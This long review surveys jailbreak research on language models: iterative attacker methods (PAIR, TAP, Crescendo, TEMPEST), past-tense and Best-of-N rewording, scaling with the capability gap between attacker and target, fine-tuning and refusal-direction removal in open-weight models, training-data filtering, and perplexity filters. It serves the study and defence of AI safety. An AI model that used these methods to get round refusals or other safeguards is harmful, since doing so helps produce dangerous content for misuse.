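Results can differ more between teams than between models. On AdvBench, with Llama Guard as judge, Qwen2.5-7B answered at most 11.0% of requests in Ma and colleagues' many-shot tests and 43.5% in Chen and colleagues'. The choice of examples may explain much of that gap. The GPT-4o figures of zero and 10% are therefore not settled, but both are far below the attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 in 2024.

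*Involuntary In-Context Learning* suggests that the weakness may remain. In April 2026, a few harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form never worked on GPT-5.4, but the same content succeeded 58% of the time in a different kind of prompt that also relied on in-context learning. OpenAI seems to have trained the model to resist the familiar question-and-answer format more than it reduced the model's underlying tendency to continue patterns.

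None of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. They also don't show whether developers have flattened the curve or only raised its starting point, since either could produce a success rate of zero at 75,000 tokens. Testing prompts several times longer would help distinguish the two. Measuring the slope directly requires the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, and Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google's models in 2024 because Google did not provide those probabilities.

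## Attacks rebuilt for each target

OpenAI could block the DAN prompts because their wording varied little between users. The attacks in this family are procedures for writing new prompts for each target, and usually for each request, so blocking earlier prompts does not stop them from producing others. Most use a second language model to write the prompts. That model also goes out of date, which makes old results hard to interpret. An attack may fail on a new target because the procedure no longer works, or only because the model writing the prompts is too weak.

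### One model writing prompts for another

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker uses the reply to write a new prompt. Two months later, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which writes several versions of the prompt at each step, drops any that have drifted from the original request, and builds on those that came closest to working.

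Both teams added newer models to their papers in 2024. The table gives the share of requests for which each method found a jailbreak, with the version date where it matters.

| Target | PAIR (Chao and colleagues) | PAIR (Mehrotra and colleagues) | TAP (Mehrotra and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% (November 2023) | 56% (June 2023) | 76% (June 2023) |
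| GPT-4 | 48% (January 2024) | 60% (June 2023) | 90% (June 2023) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 78% | 94% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 81% | 96% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 24% | 60% |

Llama-2-7B-chat is the smallest model in the table and one of the hardest to break. Someone who tested TAP only on that model would have dismissed a method that worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Results on Vicuna would have better predicted TAP's success on GPT-4o, but not how well the Claude models resisted it.

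The PAIR and TAP papers used different judges. For PAIR, Chao and colleagues sent at most 90 prompts for each of 100 requests and judged the replies with Llama Guard. When they compared judges with human experts on 100 replies, Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly counted 7% of the other replies as jailbreaks. GPT-4, the judge for TAP, missed only 7% of the jailbreaks but wrongly counted 16% of the other replies. PAIR's figures may therefore be too low and TAP's too high. Both teams cut replies off at 150 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so a judged reply could show the target beginning to comply but would seldom contain a complete answer. Nikolić and colleagues later found that PAIR could badly damage the quality of answers.

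Mehrotra and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by building new prompts for each model. Of the 49 prompts that TAP had successfully built for Vicuna, 7 also worked on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 4 worked on Claude 3 Opus. When TAP attacked those models directly, it succeeded on 45 of 50 requests for GPT-4 and 30 of 50 for Claude 3 Opus. All of these tests used models from the same period, so patches don't explain the difference. A prompt is fitted to the model it was built for, even when it reads like ordinary English.

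PAIR's attacker often wrote familiar kinds of prompts, working from three sets of instructions based on logical argument, appeals to authority and role-play. Of the 88 jailbreaks it found on Vicuna, 82 came from the role-play instructions. Training a model to refuse known role-play prompts such as DAN and AIM would not have stopped PAIR, because it could keep inventing new characters.

The choice of attacker model affected success rates from the beginning. With Vicuna-13B as the target, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests when the attacker was Mixtral, a larger open-weight model, on 78% when it was Vicuna itself, and on 69% when it was GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did worst partly because its safety training made it more likely to refuse to write attacks. For years afterwards, researchers mostly used attackers with little safety training, which were seldom the most capable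 models available.

### Escalating over a conversation

PAIR sends each prompt to the target in a new chat. In Crescendo, a method from Microsoft, the attacker instead opens a single conversation with a harmless question about the subject and asks for slightly more at each turn, drawing on what the target has already written. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, first tried it by hand on seven systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and Llama-3-70B. With at most four attempts per task, they succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of system and task. Some of the tasks were mild, such as writing a profane rant about inflation.

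The researchers then automated the method, using GPT-4 to write the questions and judge the replies. They used GPT-4 again to check those judgments for mistakes, and read the highest-scoring results themselves. They made ten independent runs for each of 50 AdvBench requests, with up to ten turns per run. On GPT-4, the attack succeeded in 56.2% of runs on average, and at least once for 98% of requests. On Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6% of runs on average, and at least once for every request. PAIR, also with GPT-4 as its attacker, averaged 40.0% on GPT-4 and 33.0% on Gemini Pro.

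An experiment on Llama-2-70B suggests why the conversation helps. The team measured how likely the model was to begin complying with a final request for a paragraph containing a swear word. The probability was 99.9% after two preparatory questions and 17.3% when the first question was left out. Because the final request was the same in both cases, a filter that reads each message separately could not have told the two requests apart.

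Defences tested only on single messages can therefore look better than they are. In earlier tests, circuit breakers, which interrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, held a range of single-message attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo runs against a model with this defence counted as successes. The automated judge was sometimes wrong, so the researchers repeated five of the attacks by hand to confirm that they worked.

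### Rewording and repeated sampling

Some methods in this family hardly need an attacker model. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that putting a harmful request in the past tense was often enough to get a model to comply. The method succeeded against GPT-4o on 88% of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, with up to 20 rewordings per request and GPT-4 as judge. Fang and colleagues rebuilt the attack in 2026 and got 83.9% on GPT-4o, so the original result was reproducible, but this doesn't show that newer models share the weakness.

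Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the cause is that refusal training contains few past-tense examples. Wei and colleagues call this kind of failure mismatched generalization. It is unexpected here because refusals carried over well to other languages and some codes, but not to another tense of the same language. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also showed that training a model on past-tense examples teaches it to refuse them, so a developer can fix this weakness once someone points it out. That is much harder to do for PAIR or TAP.

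Best-of-N jailbreaking is cruder still. It makes random superficial changes to a request and sends one variant after another until the target answers. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), 10,000 variants per request produced success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team found that success followed a power law in the number of attempts:

−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

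Here ASR is the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts, a sets the success rate for a single attempt, and b sets how quickly success rises. With the invented values a = 4 and b = 0.3, the formula gives:

| Attempts per request | Success rate | If every request were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 13% | 17% |
| 100 | 37% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 60% | almost 100% |
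| 10,000 | 78% | almost 100% |

The last column assumes that each attempt on any request has the same 1.8% chance of success. The power law rises much more slowly because requests differ. One attempt may have a 10% chance of success on one request and a one-in-a-million chance on another. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But attacks on the easy requests succeed early, and the average success rate then rises slowly because the remaining requests are harder.

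Hughes and colleagues used the formula to forecast success rates from a tenth of the attempts, but its exact form is in doubt. In their own GPT-4o results, success seemed to rise faster than the power law predicts. *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026) argues that success doesn't follow a clean power law, and that a faster rise others had reported after many attempts could come from testing a limited set of requests. A finite set has a hardest request, and once only a few of the hardest remain, the failure rate should fall exponentially with further attempts.

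Whatever the exact curve, a low success rate after 25 attempts is weak evidence of what would happen after 10,000. Errors by the judge also matter more as attempts increase. If a judge mislabels one refusal in a thousand as a jailbreak, and its errors are independent, a target that refuses 1,000 times in a row still has a 63% chance of at least one apparent jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues said a judge with fewer false alarms would let them test their power law better.

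### The capability gap

Chao and colleagues had compared three attackers, but only against Vicuna, so their comparison could not show how much the choice of attacker matters on other targets. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied both the attacker and the target. They trained 22 open-weight models further to remove their refusals, then used them to attack 29 targets, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to OpenAI's o3 and included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini models. This gave more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

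The team tested each pair on 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. They used PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which rewrites a request persuasively without using the target's replies. HarmBench's judge scored every reply afterwards and was not used in the attacks. For each pair, the team kept the highest success rate among the four methods.

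The measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. A target's vulnerability declined gradually as its score approached the strongest attacker's, about 62%, and fell quickly above that.

To describe this more exactly, they defined the capability gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

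where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The logit stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so moving from 90% to 95% counts for more than moving from 50% to 55%. They then fitted a straight line for each target, logit(ASR) = kδ + c. The median line had k = 1.73 and c = −0.79, which gives these predictions for two attackers:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Attacker scoring 62% | Attacker scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|
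| 50% | 51% | 83% |
| 62% | 31% | 68% |
| 70% | 20% | 54% |
| 80% | 9% | 31% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% |

Success falls steeply as the target becomes more capable than the attacker, with no sudden drop at the point where the two are equal. An outdated attacker can also make the success rate much lower. In the table, replacing the weaker attacker with the stronger one raises the predicted success rate from 9% to 31% against a target that scores 80%, using the same methods.

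The closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google are the best evidence for the curve. All of them scored higher than any attacker, and the line fitted to the much smaller Qwen2.5 models closely predicted how often attacks on them succeeded. The relationship between capability and attack success held for these models, even though the success rate measured on a small Qwen model would have been a poor estimate of the rate for o3.

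Llama-3-8B and the three sizes of Llama 2 resisted attacks far more than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues point out that Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests too, and that Meta appears to have trained Llama-3-8B on adversarial attacks. Later Llama models fit the usual curve again. Heavy safety training can evidently protect a weak model from a much stronger attacker, so capability alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds.

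It may not even be the main cause. More capable models are usually newer, so developers have had more time to work on their safety training and more published attacks to train them against. The team had no direct measure of safety training and used exam scores partly as a stand-in for it. Exam scores are also a rough measure of skill at attacking. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in social sciences such as psychology than with its scores in science and mathematics. That would make sense if persuasion matters, but the differences were modest. A model trained specifically to write jailbreaks might do much better than its exam scores suggest.

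The original TAP results are hard to reconcile with the curve. Vicuna-13B was much less capable than GPT-4o, yet TAP succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4o with Vicuna as the attacker. The judge may explain part of the difference, and so may Panfilov and colleagues' decision to give every target the safety instructions written for Llama 2. GPT-4o may also have had weak defences for its ability. A large capability gap seems to make success less likely, but not impossible.

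In the same study, Panfilov and colleagues instead credit Crescendo's early success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. With the same attackers and number of attempts, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP, although it did better on the more robust targets. The judge inside the attack mattered much less than the attacker. A better judge helped pick out the best prompt but hardly changed whether any of the 25 attempts succeeded.

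The team also forecast how often human testers would succeed. If a person is treated as an attacker who scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, the median line predicts success on only about 11% of requests to a model that scores 95%. This forecast is the most speculative part of the work. The team acknowledges that people learn from one successful attack and apply the lesson to the next, while its automated attackers start again with every request.

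### TEMPEST on ten models

TEMPEST (Zhou and Arel, 2025) combines TAP's branching search with multi-turn conversation. In the original tests, it succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B and 100% of requests to GPT-3.5. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Richard Young repeated the attack in December 2025 on ten newer models from eight companies, using the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The search ran several conversations at once, each with up to five turns.

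| Target | Success rate | Messages sent to the target per request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 7 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78% | 80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73% | 80 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 28 |

Model size made no clear difference. Gemma 3 has 12 billion parameters and Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion, and TEMPEST succeeded against both every time. This doesn't contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who compared exam scores rather than parameter counts, but it does suggest that a large recent model may have weak defences. TEMPEST succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B on 78% of requests, while the nonsense suffixes that Tan and colleagues built for the same model succeeded on only 4% of standard harmful requests. The studies used different judges,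 but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The highest figures probably overstate what TEMPEST adds. TEMPEST needed barely more than one message per request against Mistral Large 3, so it made little use of multiple turns. Without a comparison with plain requests, it is unclear how many the model would have answered anyway.

A further problem is that DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged whether they had worked, and was also one of the ten targets. Young had a second model, Llama Guard 3, check a sample of 500 conversations, and the two models agreed on 78.8% of them. Only DeepSeek labelled the conversation a jailbreak in 74 cases, and only Llama Guard did in 32. If Llama Guard's labels were all correct, DeepSeek overstated the success rate in this sample by about eight percentage points. Young describes this tendency as conservative and argues that it strengthens the findings,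 but counting too many successes is the less cautious error when the claim is that models are vulnerable.

The two Kimi models have the same architecture, but Kimi K2 Thinking reasons at length before it answers. It complied with 42% of requests, compared with 97% for the other model. Young attributes the difference to reasoning, which might help a model detect where a conversation is leading. But Moonshot released the two as separate models, so differences in training could also have contributed. Cogito 2.1, which Young also lists as a reasoning model, complied with 96% of requests.

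Young also cites a study that found a much smaller benefit from reasoning, in which attacks succeeded about 35% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and 39% on a version that didn't reason. Another study he cites attacked the visible reasoning itself and reduced refusals from 98% to below 2%. Extended reasoning may well help against attacks like TEMPEST, but one pair of models is too few to establish that it does so in general.

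The results show that a recent method still worked on many widely used models at the end of 2025. None of the ten targets was a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results don't show how well the method would work against the best-defended models.

### Three Claude models in 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the most detailed test of a strongly defended model family. This red-team study found fixed disguises almost useless against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Nicola Franco, who leads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, first published it in June 2026 and added Fable 5.1 in a later revision.

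Franco tested 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. TAP revised its prompts for at most three rounds, compared with ten in the original TAP paper. PAP sent a single persuasive message. A model inside the attack flagged apparent successes. The study counted these only if at least four of its five judges, each from a different company, agreed.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
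| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| TAP, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

PAIR succeeded in 7.66% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 4.70% on Fable 5, but neither run covered all the requests. Franco did not run PAIR on Fable 5.1.

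Fable 5 returned an empty reply to almost 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. When the empty replies are excluded, TAP succeeds at similar rates on all three models, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage against TAP came from not replying. Under PAP, the differences between the models remain large whether or not the empty replies are counted. An empty reply is as good as a refusal for a user's safety, but if a filter produced the empty replies, the results reflect the model's own training less than they seem to.

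The ranking of the models depends partly on how many of the five judges must agree. Fable 5 had the lowest pooled rate at every threshold. Fable 5.1 had a higher rate than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree, and a lower rate when one or two were enough. When all five had to agree, the rates were 0.82% for Fable 5, 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1.

A more serious problem with comparing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is that the attacking model changed. Franco attacked the first two models with a version of Qwen3-32B and Fable 5.1 with a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B, so the increase in success rates might reflect a better attacker. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised success by a similar factor for every method, but PAP's rate rose about eighteenfold while TAP's less than doubled. A better attacker also can't explain why Fable 5.1 was harder to break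 than Fable 5 on requests about child safety, where TAP's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

The first argument is weaker than the second. TAP can make up for a clumsy first prompt with later attempts, while PAP depends entirely on how well the attacker writes one message, so a more persuasive attacker could improve PAP much more than TAP. Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would resolve this, but Franco has not done so. It is reasonable to believe that Fable 5.1 is more susceptible to persuasion than Fable 5, but the size of the change is uncertain. The study does not include Claude Fable 5.2, which replaced Fable 5.1 in November.

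### Spent methods and outdated attackers

When an old method scores badly on a new model, the best check is to change only the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues did this on a large scale and found that stronger attackers generally did better with the same four methods. A low score from a weak attacker is therefore poor evidence that a method has stopped working, and this includes the 0% that Fang and colleagues report for TAP on GPT-5.1 with settings matched to the original paper. With newer attackers, TAP found jailbreaks for 5% to 9% of requests on the 2026 Claude models.

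Outdated attackers can't explain the whole decline, however. In 2024, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests to Claude 3 Opus with Vicuna-13B as its attacker. Two years later, with a much better attacker, its success rate on Opus 4.8 was 8.52%. Franco's judging was stricter, but accepting the vote of any single judge would have raised the pooled rate on Opus 4.8 only to 10.39%. Using fewer rounds probably made a limited difference too, since about half of TAP's apparent successes on the two Fable models came in the first round and the number fell quickly after that. Claude models have almost certainly become harder to break with TAP. The improvement could come from greater capability or from training against such attacks, and the published tests can't separate these effects.

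Trying many different approaches seems to help these attacks more than repeatedly revising one. PAIR found most of its jailbreaks with the first or second prompt in each sequence. Removing TAP's branches lowered its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%, even though the version without branches used more prompts in total. The benefit of variety may also be why Best-of-N can succeed with enough attempts, even though it doesn't adapt its prompts to the target's replies.

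Rebuilding attacks for each target helps to explain which methods last. The past-tense attack makes one kind of change to a request, and a developer can train a model on examples of that change. PAIR and TAP have an attacker model write the prompts, and a newer attacker will write prompts that Vicuna could not. Their survival is partly a matter of definition, because "TAP" in 2026 means the same search with a different attacker model. PAIR also held steady through the GPT-3.5 update of early 2024, when most other attacks weakened. This is better evidence that the method lasts, since it adapted to the new version within weeks.

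Even so, an open-ended method can fail on a particular model. PAIR never succeeded on Claude 2.1 in Chao and colleagues' main test, and PAP almost never did on Fable 5. This resistance has not always carried over to the next model. Meta's later Llama models lacked the unusual robustness of Llama 2, and PAP succeeded on Fable 5.1 about as often as TAP. An operator who relied on the earlier results when upgrading would have overestimated the newer model's protection.

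## Retraining or editing open-weight models

None of the attacks described so far change the model's parameters. With an open-weight model, an attacker can change them by training the model further (fine-tuning) or by editing them directly. In 2023, researchers showed that a little fine-tuning could remove most of a small model's safety training. Later studies got similar results with models more than ten times as large.

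### Fine-tuning on a few examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on small sets of harmful requests with harmful answers. They then tested both models on 330 other harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the team counted only replies rated 5.

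Retraining on ten examples raised the share of harmful replies from 0.3% to 50.0% on Llama-2-7B-chat and from 1.8% to 88.8% on GPT-3.5. With 100 examples, the shares were 80.0% and 91.8%. Llama-2-7B-chat had resisted role-play and PAIR better than most models of its time, but it had little protection against retraining.

The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a closed model, through the service that OpenAI sells to customers, so the result was never limited to small open models. The ten-example version cost them less than 20 cents.

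Harmless training data also weakened both models' safeguards, though less. After fine-tuning on a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies to 31.8% of the requests, up from 5.5%, and Llama-2-7B-chat to 16.1%, up from 0.3%. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own business could make it less safe without meaning to.

### Why so little training undoes so much

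One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the pretrained models they were built from. On harmful answers, the two versions of each model differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

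The pretrained Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests. When the team started the model's replies with a refusal phrase, it usually kept refusing, and the rate of harmful replies fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore seem safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal.

The arithmetic shows why this is fragile. If x is a request, h a harmful answer and h₁ its first token, then

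P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Suppose the two factors are 0.5 and 0.8 (invented numbers), so the probability of the harmful answer is 40%. Safety training that cuts only the first factor, to 0.001, reduces this probability to 0.08%. The second factor is still 0.8, so any later training that restores the first to 0.5 brings the probability back to 40%.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly restores harmful behavior because training changes a model most where its predictions are furthest from the examples, which for a safety-trained model is at the start of a harmful answer. In a 2024 study, six small parameter updates raised Llama-2-7B-chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

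Shallow training can't be the whole explanation. The team also trained Llama-2-7B-chat to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. When they started its reply with a long harmful passage, it gave a harmful answer 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original model. GCG's success rate on AdvBench requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. But fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the improved model's safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also made safety training reach deeper into the answer on three models. It reports better resistance to harmful openings, which is a different test from resistance to retraining.

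A second line of work looks at the model's internal activity. The refusal direction that Ball and colleagues used to study suffixes comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models from five families. Editing the parameters could remove it permanently, with little effect on the models' other abilities.

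Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, though they seem to share a common core. Removing a direction also left some parts of the refusal mechanism in place. *Minionese* (2026) cites 2025 research that found families of directions that can control refusal, and other research in which models represented harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found internal signs of harm that grew clearer as a harmful answer went on.

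These corrections matter for explaining refusal, but removing one direction was still enough to disable most refusals in all 13 models.

### Does it get harder with size?

Arditi and colleagues edited models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, so their results can be compared across sizes within a model family. The table shows the edit's success rates on 159 HarmBench requests, as scored by HarmBench's own judge. Without the edit or any other attack, these models answered fewer than 10% of the requests.

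| Model | With the developer's standing instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Size made almost no difference for Qwen. The edit worked less well on the two larger Llama 2 models than on the smallest, but the 70-billion-parameter version was no more resistant than the 13-billion one. The standing instructions protected Llama 2 well, especially at the larger sizes. But anyone who runs the model can leave them out, so the right-hand column better shows what a determined user could get.

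Before releasing GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, OpenAI trained a version of it to comply with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). This version's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA stayed about the same. Retraining overcame refusals more thoroughly than TEMPEST had on the unmodified model, and it does not require a new attack for each request.

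Wallace and colleagues point out that developers had usually judged the risk of an open release by how often the released model refused. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released GPT-OSS-120B scored zero because it refused every question, while the modified version scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

The team then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, imagining an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. None of the models tested, including o3, could complete a simulated network attack without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI believes a model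 could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the study contributed to its decision to release it.

That reassurance depended on what the model could do, not on its refusals, and models have since become more capable. In 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. The institutes judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it instructions and network access. They used a different simulation from OpenAI's, so comparing the two results doesn't give the exact improvement.

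According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking tasks without objection. It had few safeguards to remove in this area, so it provides little evidence about removing them. That leaves GPT-OSS-120B as the largest model covered here that was measured both before and after modification. Up to that size, there is no sign that safety training generally becomes harder to remove. A larger model costs more to retrain and run, but it is also more useful to an attacker once its refusals are gone.

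### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If safety training only hides dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. Those models did much worse on questions about biological threats than models trained on unfiltered data, but about as well on other subjects.

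The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models still did poorly after 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred updates. Circuit breakers, one of those safeguards, wore off even when the team trained the models on unrelated encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models did not change.

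O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 updates is not many for someone who already has the equipment. They think good training material may be the greater obstacle, since even the fairly harmless collection of questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering has clear limits:

- It doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breakers helped here, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied passage together.
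- It doesn't seem to prevent harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as abusive language or willingness to comply. In other models whose developers had filtered out toxic text, the team found no consistent gain in resistance to retraining.

The evidence for filtering also comes from small models. They had no chat training, were weaker than other models of their size, and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. The two available tests of larger models gave less encouraging results, though neither repeats the original experiment.

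OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in GPT-OSS-120B's pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues trained this model and o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had not had this reduction, to stop refusing. The two models then scored about the same on biology. This suggests that partial filtering may achieve little, but it doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the material is much weaker than removing it.

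Moonshot tried something similar to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company removed security-related data from two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

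Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts prevented 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the gain presumably came from better general coding ability, which Moonshot didn't want to remove. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so the cuts left the original pretraining untouched. Filtering may work better for specialised facts about pathogens than for a skill that overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Moonshot's comparison covers only the model as released, so it doesn't show how easily someone could restore the missing ability by retraining.

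### Released weights and closed services

OpenAI could stop most of the shared role-play prompts by updating GPT-3.5, but no developer can update a model that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report as saying that there is no way to roll back every existing copy. Llama-2-7B-chat is as easy to retrain today as it was in 2023, and a safer successor doesn't replace the copies people already have. Downloaded models also run without a separate filter unless the user installs one.

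It is not yet known whether the next open-weight model will be as easy to change. Filtering the training data is the most promising way to make it harder, at least for some kinds of knowledge, though it might not work. No published method has yet preserved a model's refusals through sustained retraining.

Customers of closed services can't edit a model's parameters, because they never receive them. They can fine-tune the model only if the company offers this, and the company then sees the training data, controls the training and can withdraw the result. It can also impose protections that the owner of a downloaded copy could leave out. When the 2023 team mixed 100 examples of safe behaviour into their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful replies fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. In the 2024 study, a form of training that protected the opening words of an answer held the rate on Llama-2-7B-chat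 to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning.

Screening customers' data may not be enough. In 2023, researchers raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers to 87.3% with a training set that contained nothing openly harmful, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged it. They told OpenAI about their findings before publishing and expected that the company might add protections, so their GPT-3.5 figures describe OpenAI's service at the time and are poor evidence about any fine-tuning service now. The figures for Llama-2-7B-chat still apply to every copy of that model.

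## Defences tested on small models and the guarded systems in use now

Researchers began publishing defences within months of the first jailbreak papers. They tested many of these defences on the same small models, against attacks that predated them. A defence can do very well in such a test and still fail once attackers adapt to it.

### Two defences from 2023

The nonsense suffixes that GCG produces look nothing like ordinary writing, so a program should be able to spot them. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried to do this with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

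log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it).

If the model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/20, the sentence's perplexity is 20. A nonsense suffix whose tokens each get a probability of 1/5,000 has a perplexity of 5,000. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. A stricter version checks the prompt a few words at a time, so that a long ordinary request can't hide a strange ending.

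Jain and colleagues set the perplexity threshold just high enough to let every plain AdvBench request through, since the filter was meant to catch strange text rather than harmful text. They tested it on five chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Without a filter, GCG suffixes succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 96% of those to Guanaco-7B. The basic filter caught all the suffixes on four of the models and 99% on the fifth, while a stricter version caught them all on every model. But the stricter filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary requests on average, and 15% when Vicuna calculated the perplexity. The team thought this was far too many for a filter that rejects whatever it flags.

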